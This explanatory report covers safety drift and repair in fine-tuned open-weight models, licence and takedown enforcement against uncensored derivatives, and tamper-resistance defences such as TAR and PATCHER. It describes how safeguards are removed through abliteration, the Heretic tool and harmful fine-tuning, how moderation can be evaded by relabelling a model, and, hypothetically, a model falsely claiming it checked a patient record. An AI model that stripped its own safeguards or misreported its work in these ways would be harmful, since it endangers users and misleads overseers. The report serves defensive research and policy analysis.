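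Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a collection of repair methods that a maker can run and score in the same way. They fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five fields. The models refused fewer harmful requests afterwards in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, but training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 78.1% to 13.6%.

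They then compared three families of repair. The simplest patch takes an extra-cautious version of the model, subtracts the original weights, and adds a fraction of the difference to the derivative:

θ′ = θ_derivative + α(θ_cautious − θ_original)

The other two families need more training. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty or correction that preserves the model's refusals. Unlearning trains the finished derivative not to give a set of harmful answers. The table shows average refusal rates for one method from each family.

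| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Patched | Retrained | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The patch takes seconds and worked well on mild damage. The methods that worked better on severe damage can take hours, and retraining also requires the original fine-tuning data, which someone who downloaded a stranger's derivative won't have.

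Most of the repaired models refuse more often than the original did, which is a reason for caution because a model that refused everything would score 100% on this measure. Seth and colleagues warn that the average doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from indiscriminate ones. One method in the library, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero.

Their medical case is close to the clinic's. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. Its score on a medical exam barely changed, but the share of harmful requests it refused on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. The best patch, SafeMerge, took 4.3 seconds and left the exam score intact. It raised refusals to 72.0%, recovering about half of what the model had lost. A simpler patch at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and wrecked the model's medical knowledge. The clinic would therefore need someone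 who knows how to try several strengths and test each one.

In the second case, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general tests fell by only 4 points. But on adversarial prompts about fair lending, it refused nothing and cited characteristics such as sex or religion in 95.8% of its answers. After patching and steering, it still cited them in 83.3%. The original model had done so in 66.7%, so even a perfect repair would only have restored a poor baseline. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts.

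Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to restore safety without causing needless refusals. Like Han and Takahashi, they add the original model's refusal direction to the weights, but only within the part of each weight matrix's output that is most active on harmful prompts. Compliance with harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6% in a medical Llama 2 and from 20.0% to 5.4% in a medical Gemma 2. Refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 0.2 points across five models, compared with 15.0 points for SafeMerge.

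That looks much better than the patches above, but Chhabra and colleagues measured needless refusals on ordinary Alpaca instructions, which seldom sound dangerous. Han and Takahashi included harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, which makes their test harder and closer to a clinic's daily work. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned their settings separately for each model.

These patches restore refusals, but that fixes only part of the problem in an emergently misaligned model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested two repairs on misaligned models that process images and text, assuming that the repairer did not know which harmful data had caused the misalignment. Further training on benign answers helped more than steering, which helped moderately, but substantial misalignment remained after both.

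### Filtering the answers

A filter on the finished model blocks any request or reply that the classifier flags. Fine-tuning the chat model leaves the classifier unchanged, so if the clinic's model now explains how to poison someone, Llama Guard can still flag the answer. Filtering therefore suits safety drift, where the harm is usually visible in the text.

A safety classifier should also catch the more obvious forms of emergent misalignment, such as a reply that urges a bored user to take an overdose. Subtler forms are harder to catch because detecting them can require information that isn't in the text the classifier labels. For example, a classifier would need to know the correct dose of a drug to detect a reply that recommends twice the safe dose in a kind and careful tone. It would need a log of the model's actions to detect that the model has falsely assured a doctor that it checked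 a patient's record.

Some versions of Llama Guard have a category for specialised medical, legal and financial advice, but it covers good advice as well as bad. In a clinic, it would constantly flag ordinary letters unless staff switched it off. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the clinic could write a policy against wrong doses, but the classifier would still have to recognise a wrong dose. Seth and colleagues ran a filter in their lending case but did not report how much it contributed.

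### Who has to run the tools

The hobbyist can ignore these measures. He can choose not to run a classifier, or delete the line of code that calls one bundled with the software. Han and Takahashi designed their adapter so that a user can remove it as easily as attach it. They also warn that applying it with the sign reversed weakens refusals, and they recommend releasing such files in stages. Heretic already computes a refusal direction from scratch, so a published adapter would save the hobbyist very little work.

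The clinic would welcome the tools, but it has to know that it needs them. Seth and colleagues point out that the drift is in the derivative, not the released model, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair it.

The exception is a company that runs the model for other people. If the hobbyist uploads his uncensored model to a service that runs it on its own servers, the service can put a classifier in front of it without his consent. A software firm that sells the clinic's model to other clinics can do the same. Han and Takahashi intended their adapter for such companies. The company identifies the base model, applies the matching patch, and decides whether to offer the result or block it.

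For models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals, a classifier is probably a better choice than a patch. Among the larger models that Han and Takahashi patched, uncensored derivatives tended to improve less than others, and a separate classifier doesn't depend on what the maker did to the weights.

The original developer can make filtering cheap for hosts by publishing a good classifier, but each host decides whether to use it. Some hosts, such as Abliteration.ai, have little reason to, because they sell models that don't refuse requests.

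## Licences, takedown notices and hosting rules

A developer can't make the hobbyist run a filter, but it can use the licence, which sets the terms for copying and changing the weights, to forbid him to remove the model's refusals. If he breaks those terms, the developer can demand that he delete the model, ask websites to take it down, or sue him. His risk of facing these measures depends a good deal on which model he downloaded.

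### What each licence forbids

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets anyone modify the weights and publish the result if they follow a separate acceptable use policy. These policies differ between versions of Llama. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for terrorism, malware, fraud, illegal weapons and many other purposes, but has no clause on removing safeguards. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) does not allow users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", which abliteration plainly does. Someone who abliterated Llama 3 could argue that they had only edited the model and had not yet used it for a prohibited purpose.

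Google had similar rules for every Gemma model before Gemma 4. Anyone who accepts the *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) also accepts the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". It is debatable whether this covers abliteration, because a refusal is a tendency in the weights, not a filter. But the same clause bans intentionally driving the model to break the rest of the policy, which most users of an uncensored model would eventually do. For example, the policy prohibits sexual chatbots, the most common advertised purpose of uncensored models, with an exception for artistic work.

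The OpenRAIL family of behavioural-use licences became well known in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model BLOOM. Anyone who makes a derivative must pass the list of forbidden uses on to their own users. Stable Diffusion's version has no clause on removing safeguards, but it forbids using the model to give medical advice, so a clinic that read the list might decide not to use a model under this licence.

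Apache 2.0 and MIT are ordinary software licences that don't list prohibited uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 are released under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek's R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 under MIT. Anyone can remove the refusals from one of these models and publish the result without breaching the licence, as long as they keep the required notices. Criminal law still applies to what they do with the model.

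| Licence | Bans listed harmful uses | Bans removing refusals | What a published derivative must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Yes | No explicit clause | Licence text, attribution, a name starting with "Llama" |
| Llama 4 | Yes | Yes, if intentional | Licence text, attribution, a name starting with "Llama" |
| Gemma before version 4 | Yes | Probably | Licence text, the use restrictions, a notice of changes |
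| OpenRAIL (Stable Diffusion) | Yes | No explicit clause | Licence text, the use restrictions, a notice of changes |
| Apache 2.0 | No | No | Licence text, existing notices, a notice of changes |
| MIT | No | No | Copyright notice and licence text |

The clause in the Llama 4 policy covers only what is done "intentionally". The clinic's adapter also weakened the refusals, but nobody meant it to, so the clinic has not broken that clause.

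### The newest models have dropped the restrictions

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma release to carry that licence. The company presented the change as a benefit to developers, who would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service" (*Gemma 4*, 2026). By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. The older terms still apply to earlier Gemma models.

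Weidmann, who created Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times. Gemma 4's licence allows this, whereas Google could have argued that doing the same to Gemma 3 broke that model's terms.

Meta followed in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, released under the Apache 2.0 licence (Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026; Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called the licence "markedly different from Llama" (Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Meta has also promised an open-weight version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*).

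The reasons seem to be commercial. Constellation Research cites businesses' desire for control over their models, and Saini cites competition for developers with Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A company's lawyers already know Apache 2.0, while a custom licence takes time to review and may rule out the company's intended use. Meta, for instance, does not license Llama 4's multimodal models to companies based in the European Union. A clinic in Madrid that respects the licence can't adapt one of these models, though it may use a finished product that contains one. A hobbyist there can ignore the restriction at little risk.

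The developers best known for putting behavioural restrictions in their language model licences have released their newest models without those restrictions. As people move from Llama and the older Gemmas to these models, fewer deliberately misaligned derivatives will break a licence.

### What happens after a breach

If a user breaks the Llama licence, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Google may do the same under its terms for older Gemma models, which also require the user to delete and stop using every derivative in their possession. Google also reserves the right to restrict usage "remotely or otherwise". It could do so for a service that runs on its own cloud, but it cannot remotely disable a model stored on a private disk.

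If the hobbyist abliterates Llama 4 and keeps the result at home, Meta has no way of finding out. If he publishes it with "uncensored" in the name, the label attracts users and gives Meta evidence, but Meta still has to find out who he is. Both companies' licences require disputes to go to courts in California, and a judgment there is of limited use against an anonymous person in another country. Meta would also find it hard to calculate how much money it lost when someone modified a free model.

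No court has clearly settled whether copyright protects model weights. In the United States, copyright requires a human author, and an automatic procedure sets the numbers in a weight file. Developers can reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training method. The question matters because copyright binds everyone who copies a work, including people who have never heard of the licence.

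Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta and Google both treat use of the model as agreement. A court may well accept this for someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's website. It is less likely to accept it for someone who downloaded a compressed copy from a stranger's page that never mentioned Meta's terms. Google tries to address this by requiring everyone who passes on an older Gemma model to put the use restrictions into their own terms, "as an enforceable provision". If one person leaves the restrictions out, people who get the model through that person are not bound by them.

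Under the Llama licence, people own the modifications they make, and a LoRA adapter that removes refusals contains none of Meta's original weights. Meta could still call the adapter a derivative work, but the claim would probably be weaker than one against a full copy of the model.

These doubts matter less for a company, which has a name, an address and customers who ask about legal risk. A letter from Meta's lawyers may be enough to make it comply. But a company can also avoid Meta's licence by choosing a different base model. Abliteration.ai built its uncensored service on a GLM model, and Z.AI releases that family under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how a model is used.

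### How often the terms get lost

People often drop licence terms as they pass models on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences from models on Hugging Face to the software on GitHub that uses them. In 35.5% of these steps from model to application, the application's developer removed restrictive clauses by offering the software under a permissive licence. The application's developer cannot waive the original model developer's conditions, but the next user sees only the permissive licence and may reasonably believe that it applies.

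Laufer and colleagues saw the same tendency between models. Along family trees, licences drifted from restrictive to permissive terms, often in breach of the parent model's licence. A later audit by Jewitt's group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found that few models and datasets include a valid text of their stated licence. Many have only a label such as "apache-2.0" on the download page.

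Most of this is probably carelessness. Choosing a licence on an upload form takes one click, and someone who has just fine-tuned a Llama model to summarise recipes may pick the familiar option without thinking. These studies show that behavioural restrictions often fail to reach the people they are meant to bind, but because they measure only paperwork, they don't show how many people use models for forbidden purposes. A well-meaning developer may breach a licence by leaving out a notice, and someone using a later derivative may never learn that Meta forbids using the model to create malware.

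### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026 a company representing Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the project's published reply, which said the project was "recanting" and had removed every Llama derivative from the model repositories it controls. The reply was openly mocking. It was signed by the "Chief Heretic" and ended with a pledge to keep AI in the hands of "those who have always known what is best for humanity".

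The project complied on the narrow point. In case of more trouble, it also set up a second copy of its code on Codeberg, a site hosted in Germany, and planned more copies. It announced work on technical measures to keep its models available without depending on any one company.

The program itself stayed available. Heretic contains no Llama weights, so a copyright claim over the weights would not cover it. Meta might have had a better claim for breach of contract, because the Llama 4 policy forbids users to remove safety measures or "facilitate" their removal, and writing and distributing Heretic would seem to facilitate it. But that claim works only against someone who has accepted the Llama terms, and a tool that handles many model families can clearly be used without Llama. Techyon does not give the legal ground for Meta's notice, which could also have concerned something else, such as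 a missing attribution or the use of Meta's trademark.

The removal made little practical difference to anyone who wanted an uncensored Llama. They could still download the original model and run Heretic on it. Many other accounts publish uncensored Llama models, and the notice applied to only one project. Compressed copies of the removed models may also remain on other accounts.

Weidmann ended development of Heretic on 28 November 2026 for reasons that he did not tie to Meta, so the end of the project does not count as a success for licence enforcement. Heretic is free software, so other programmers may continue it. Existing versions still run, but they may not work on new models whose internal design differs from that of the models Weidmann supported.

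### How much of the supply a developer could reach

Meta could in principle send the same notice to every account that hosts an uncensored Llama. Counts of uncensored repositories on Hugging Face give a rough idea of how much this would remove. About 57% of the repositories descend from Western base models, and Llama accounts for about 52% of those, so its share of the total is

0.57 × 0.52 ≈ 0.30

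or roughly 30%.

This estimate is uncertain because some repositories' base models can't be identified. If, for illustration, a fifth of all repositories had no identifiable base and the 57% described only the rest, known Llama derivatives would make up about 24% of the total. The true share could then be from 24% to 44%, depending on how many of the unidentified models were also derived from Llama.

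Even at the top of that range, more than half of the repositories would remain. Someone who lost access to an uncensored Llama could switch to an uncensored Qwen of similar size, with little effect on most of what they might want to do. Google could also act against derivatives of the older Gemma models, but neither Google nor Meta has any claim on models that other developers released under Apache or MIT licences.

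There is no sign that the notice to Heretic reduced the overall supply of abliterated and uncensored models. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. In July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. The May and July counts cover different labels, so they don't show how much the supply grew between those months, but a large fall would probably have been visible.

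A developer that wants a website to remove a copy can send a takedown notice. Hugging Face's procedure, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, begins with a complaint from someone who believes that a page infringes their intellectual property. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice. If the counter-notice meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face informs the complainant, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. If Meta were the complainant, it would have to decide whether to argue in court that copyright protects its weights, which is doubtful. Losing would weaken every later notice. This may be a reason to prefer letters, which usually work without a court case.

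### What hosting sites remove

A hosting website can delete a model without proving that anyone infringed copyright, because it owns the servers and its users have accepted its rules. Hugging Face can also suspend an uploader's account. Its rules apply to derivatives of MIT-licensed models in the same way as to derivatives of Llama.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists content meant for gaining unauthorised access to systems or generating malicious code among the material Hugging Face prohibits. According to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, the company may also moderate material outside its listed categories. It could presumably use that power against uncensored models in general, but it has not done so, as the site hosts thousands of models openly labelled as uncensored.

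Hugging Face sometimes removes hostile variants. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive cyber operations. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises an investigation of the case by the news site Transformer. The same maker still had other models on Hugging Face with labels such as "unrestricted". One was also based on GLM-5.3 and, according to its page, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative that it said could produce ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes.

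The capability behind these labels is real but limited. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for a known browser vulnerability in 12% of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests.

The October removal suggests that moderators respond mainly to how a maker describes a model. This is understandable, because reading a description takes a minute, while finding out what a large model can do requires expensive testing. But a maker can easily evade removal by deleting the words "offensive cyber operations", calling the model "unrestricted" and uploading the same file. Removal may therefore work better against people who want to advertise to criminals on a public site than against those who are content to be found by a search for "abliterated".

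GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, takes a similar approach in its rules on sexual imagery, extremist material and other harmful synthetic media. *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists the evidence moderators may consider, including a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and the support its maintainers give. This works better for applications than for weights, because a moderator can read a malicious program's instructions to see what it is meant to do.

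Hugging Face could instead ban every model that someone has deliberately stripped of refusals. Experts who commented on Transformer's findings disagreed about whether the benefits of such models justify the danger. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, sees obvious risks in giving them away and wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting policy, but he accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, would like people to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all of its limits.

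A ban would hurt people like the court staff who need violent evidence summarised accurately. It would also push some makers to sites with no rules, where their models would be harder to count. But most casual users look for models on Hugging Face, and some would not search further. For them, a ban would do more than a licence that allows the same download. It would do little to stop a skilled criminal, who can remove a model's refusals himself.

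### Licences and accidents

A ban on removing safeguards does not help the clinic, which never tried to remove any. The clause that comes closest to helping is a disclosure duty in the Llama 3 and Llama 4 policies, which forbid a maker to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of an AI system.

The clause requires disclosure only of "known" dangers. The clinic hasn't noticed that its model's refusals are weaker, so it has nothing to disclose and complies with the licence. The clause may even discourage testing slightly, because a clinic that looks for faults and finds one must then disclose it, a duty that a less careful clinic avoids.

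A developer could write a better clause, requiring anyone who publishes a derivative to test the model on a short set of harmful and innocent questions before and after fine-tuning, and to post both results. Careless makers would still ignore it, judging by how many fail to include the licence text, which would take far less work. Good-faith makers who read the terms would at least learn that fine-tuning can damage refusals, a warning missing from most training guides.

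Hugging Face already imposes a duty on users that does not depend on what they know about their models. According to ConductAtlas, before uploading anything, they must take appropriate steps to reduce the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. A maker who never tested his model could break this rule without realising it. The rule covers only those two kinds of harm, and it does not apply to the clinic, which does not upload its model.

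Licence terms about labelling may help more. Google requires makers of derivatives to mark the files they have changed, and Meta requires the names of published derivatives to start with "Llama". Someone who downloads such a model can tell that it is a derivative and which family it came from. A host needs this information to choose a repair, since a patch like Han and Takahashi's fits only derivatives of one base model. A notice of changes doesn't show whether the model's refusals are weaker, but it gives users a reason to check.

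If the clinic's model harms someone, the licence protects the developer. Meta and Google both supply their models without a warranty and make the user responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate. That gives the clinic a financial reason to test its model, but only if someone there has read the terms and understood that training may have removed the model's refusals.

European law rarely fills this gap. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the clinic's 20,000 notes average 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the clinic trains on them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. If the original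 developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 5 trillion, or about 170,000 times what the clinic used. Abliteration involves no training, so the hobbyist is even further below the threshold.

Under a separate rule in the Act, a company that gives a general AI system a purpose the Act classes as high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The clinic's letter-writing tool would probably not count as high-risk, but if the clinic later used the same model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would have to test the system and manage its risks, whether or not anyone had meant to weaken the model's refusals.

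## Training weights to resist tampering

Developers who train weights to resist tampering prepare them before release so that later changes either leave a safeguard in place or ruin the model. They aim to make the hobbyist's script fail, whereas a licence can only deter him through the threat of consequences.

### Resistance as a cost

No known method makes a safeguard permanent, so researchers treat tamper resistance as the amount of data, computing power and skill that someone needs to undo a safeguard and still have a useful model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

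The cost of undoing a safeguard in weights θ can be written as

cost(θ) = min c(a), over all changes a for which H(a(θ)) ≥ h and U(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 U(θ)

Here c(a) is the cost of making the change a, H is the model's harmfulness afterwards, h is the level of harmfulness the attacker wants, and U is the model's score on ordinary tasks. The formula takes the minimum because an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Testers can therefore find only an upper limit on this minimum cost, since a 27th attack may succeed even if the first 26 fail.

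The condition on U comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which counts an attack only if the model loses at most a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without that limit, training Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible cut its score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to help with a weapon but be unable to help much.

Only one person has to pay the cost, because everyone else can download the stripped model.

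### How TAR rehearses an attack

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can run, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. They exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

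TAR mainly protects against the recovery of dangerous knowledge. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, training the model so that its internal states become random noise when it processes dangerous text. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this safeguard alone lowered the score on a biosecurity test to near chance, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

The developer then rehearses such attacks during training. In an inner loop, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In an outer loop, it checks how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times. The objective has two parts:

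minimise λ₁ E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_keep(θ)

L_resist is low when the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. L_keep applies to the model before any attack and penalises both poor predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's internal states on that text. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms. In the biosecurity experiments, raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered the average score after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%.

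An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects the copy through all 64 steps, which takes too much memory and time. TAR uses a shortcut. It works out which adjustment would improve the attacked copy, θ′, and applies that adjustment to the original:

θ ← θ − η[λ₁ ∇L_resist(θ′) + λ₂ ∇L_keep(θ)]

where η is the step size. Researchers call this adversarial meta-learning. Ordinary meta-learning looks for weights that a little fine-tuning can adapt to a new task, and TAR looks for weights that a particular kind of fine-tuning can't adapt.

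The choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually blocked the simulated attack throughout. Maximizing the attacker's prediction error, an obvious alternative, produced an enormous error in the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered.

The tests of tamper resistance used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject and multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to dangerous topics, not the dangerous knowledge itself.

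| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same biosecurity attacks, the model protected by the best rival method had recovered to 61.3%. The difference is large, but an average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. The average would have been about 35.5% if six of the 26 attacks had restored all the knowledge and the other 20 had restored none. However, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that most attacks left performance near chance, and that TAR resisted LoRA and similar methods unevenly.

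### Other defences

RepNoise, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the internal states that harmful questions and answers produce towards random noise at every layer. It aims to leave an attacker nothing to recover. Its developers reported that a defended Llama-2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose a body of knowledge. They can look successful until somebody fine-tunes the model. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. An attacker could not teach a model much virology with 100 examples, so the knowledge had presumably stayed in the weights in some form.

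SEAM aims to make harmful training backfire. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, its developers add a penalty equal to

cos(∇L_harmful, ∇L_harmless)

which is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. A step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at harmless ones, and the attacker ends up with a model that can't do much of anything.

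Convergence control is meant to slow harmful training. In the textbook case of a bowl-shaped loss, reducing the error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes roughly κ ln(1/ε) steps, where κ is the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its shallowest. If a developer could raise κ a hundredfold for harmful tasks, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports impossibility results for this approach and suggests that cryptographic methods and changes to model architecture are more promising.

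A newer method, PATCHER, extends the idea behind TAR. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts from the observation that TAR rehearses short attacks because it has to run a new one for every update. PATCHER runs a long attack, records the total change it made to the weights as a vector δ, and reuses that vector for many updates. Each update lowers

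α L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_safe(θ)

so that the model gives safe answers both with and without the attack added. The table shows how often a small Qwen model complied with harmful requests from one benchmark after an attacker had fine-tuned all its weights on each of three datasets.

| Attacker's dataset | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
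| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's headline 67.5% reduction compared with the second-best method comes from the first row. The reduction is only about 6% in the last row, and an attacker can choose that dataset. TAR did worse here than ordinary safety training. These figures come from the developers themselves, and the history of earlier methods is a reason to wait for independent results.

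### How the claims fared

The first version of TAR was claimed to resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each of the original attacks five times on the released TAR and RepNoise models, with the examples in a random order.

The developers' published results all fell within the range of the new ones, but the defenses largely failed in the worst runs. For RepNoise, at two of the learning rates its developers had used, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, the most successful run of each of three attacks brought the score on the biosecurity questions back above 60%, close to the original model's. Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks more reliable.

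An attacker who fails can try again. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer who tests the attack only once will probably see it fail and conclude that the defence holds.

Tamirisa and colleagues found a fault in the software that shuffled their data. Because of it, they had tested the model against attacks that presented data in orders already used in training. After they corrected the fault, resistance was consistent at 500 attack steps but varied between runs at 1,000. They now claim in their paper that the model resists hundreds of steps.

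Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that the first released TAR model had never fully lost the knowledge it was meant to forget. It scored near chance in the standard format, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in the ordinary chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology text accidentally included in the data the model was supposed to remember. They released a second version, which no longer had this weakness but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

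### What TamperBench found

Those re-tests covered two defences, whereas TamperBench applies the same attacks and scoring to many models so they can be compared. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the nine kinds of tampering they used, two imitate well-meaning fine-tuning, six train on harmful material in different ways, and one disturbs the model's internal states while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit on lost ability.

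The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

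TAR performed best among the defended Llamas, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%. Wrongly formatted answers caused some of that drop, but the score was still only 24% with a grader that allowed for format. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal states for harmful and harmless requests apart, preserved the model's abilities but barely lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.87.

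Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune or SDD, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.04 of the undefended versions' scores. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the models were still highly harmful after attack. The CTRL result may be due more to the training data and settings than to the defence, since plain training on the same data mix did similar damage.

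The ranking depends somewhat on the grader. A second automatic grader gave the released TAR model an average of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended Llama, a much bigger benefit than the main grader showed. TAR may therefore be more effective than the main results suggest, though a badly weakened model would also tend to write less convincing answers, which could lower its score.

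Developers' papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reviewed that literature and found that outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. That is fewer steps than a routine fine-tuning job takes. The clinic's training run, for example, would take 1,875 steps if it went through its 20,000 notes three times in batches of 32.

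A count of steps also doesn't show how resistance changes during the attack. A defence that weakens gradually from the start and one that holds for 900 steps and then collapses could get the same score on a single test at step 1,000. *TamperTest* monitors a model throughout the attack and summarises the result as a "tamper resistance integral", which developers can compare across models.

In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues again found that published defences of this kind were weak. Bengio and colleagues had already called technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "immature", and the tests since then give little reason to revise that judgement.

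### Refusals, knowledge and character

Much of the disagreement about whether tamper resistance works comes from treating different safeguards as one. Refusals are the hardest to protect because the model can already produce the harmful answer, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After attack, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

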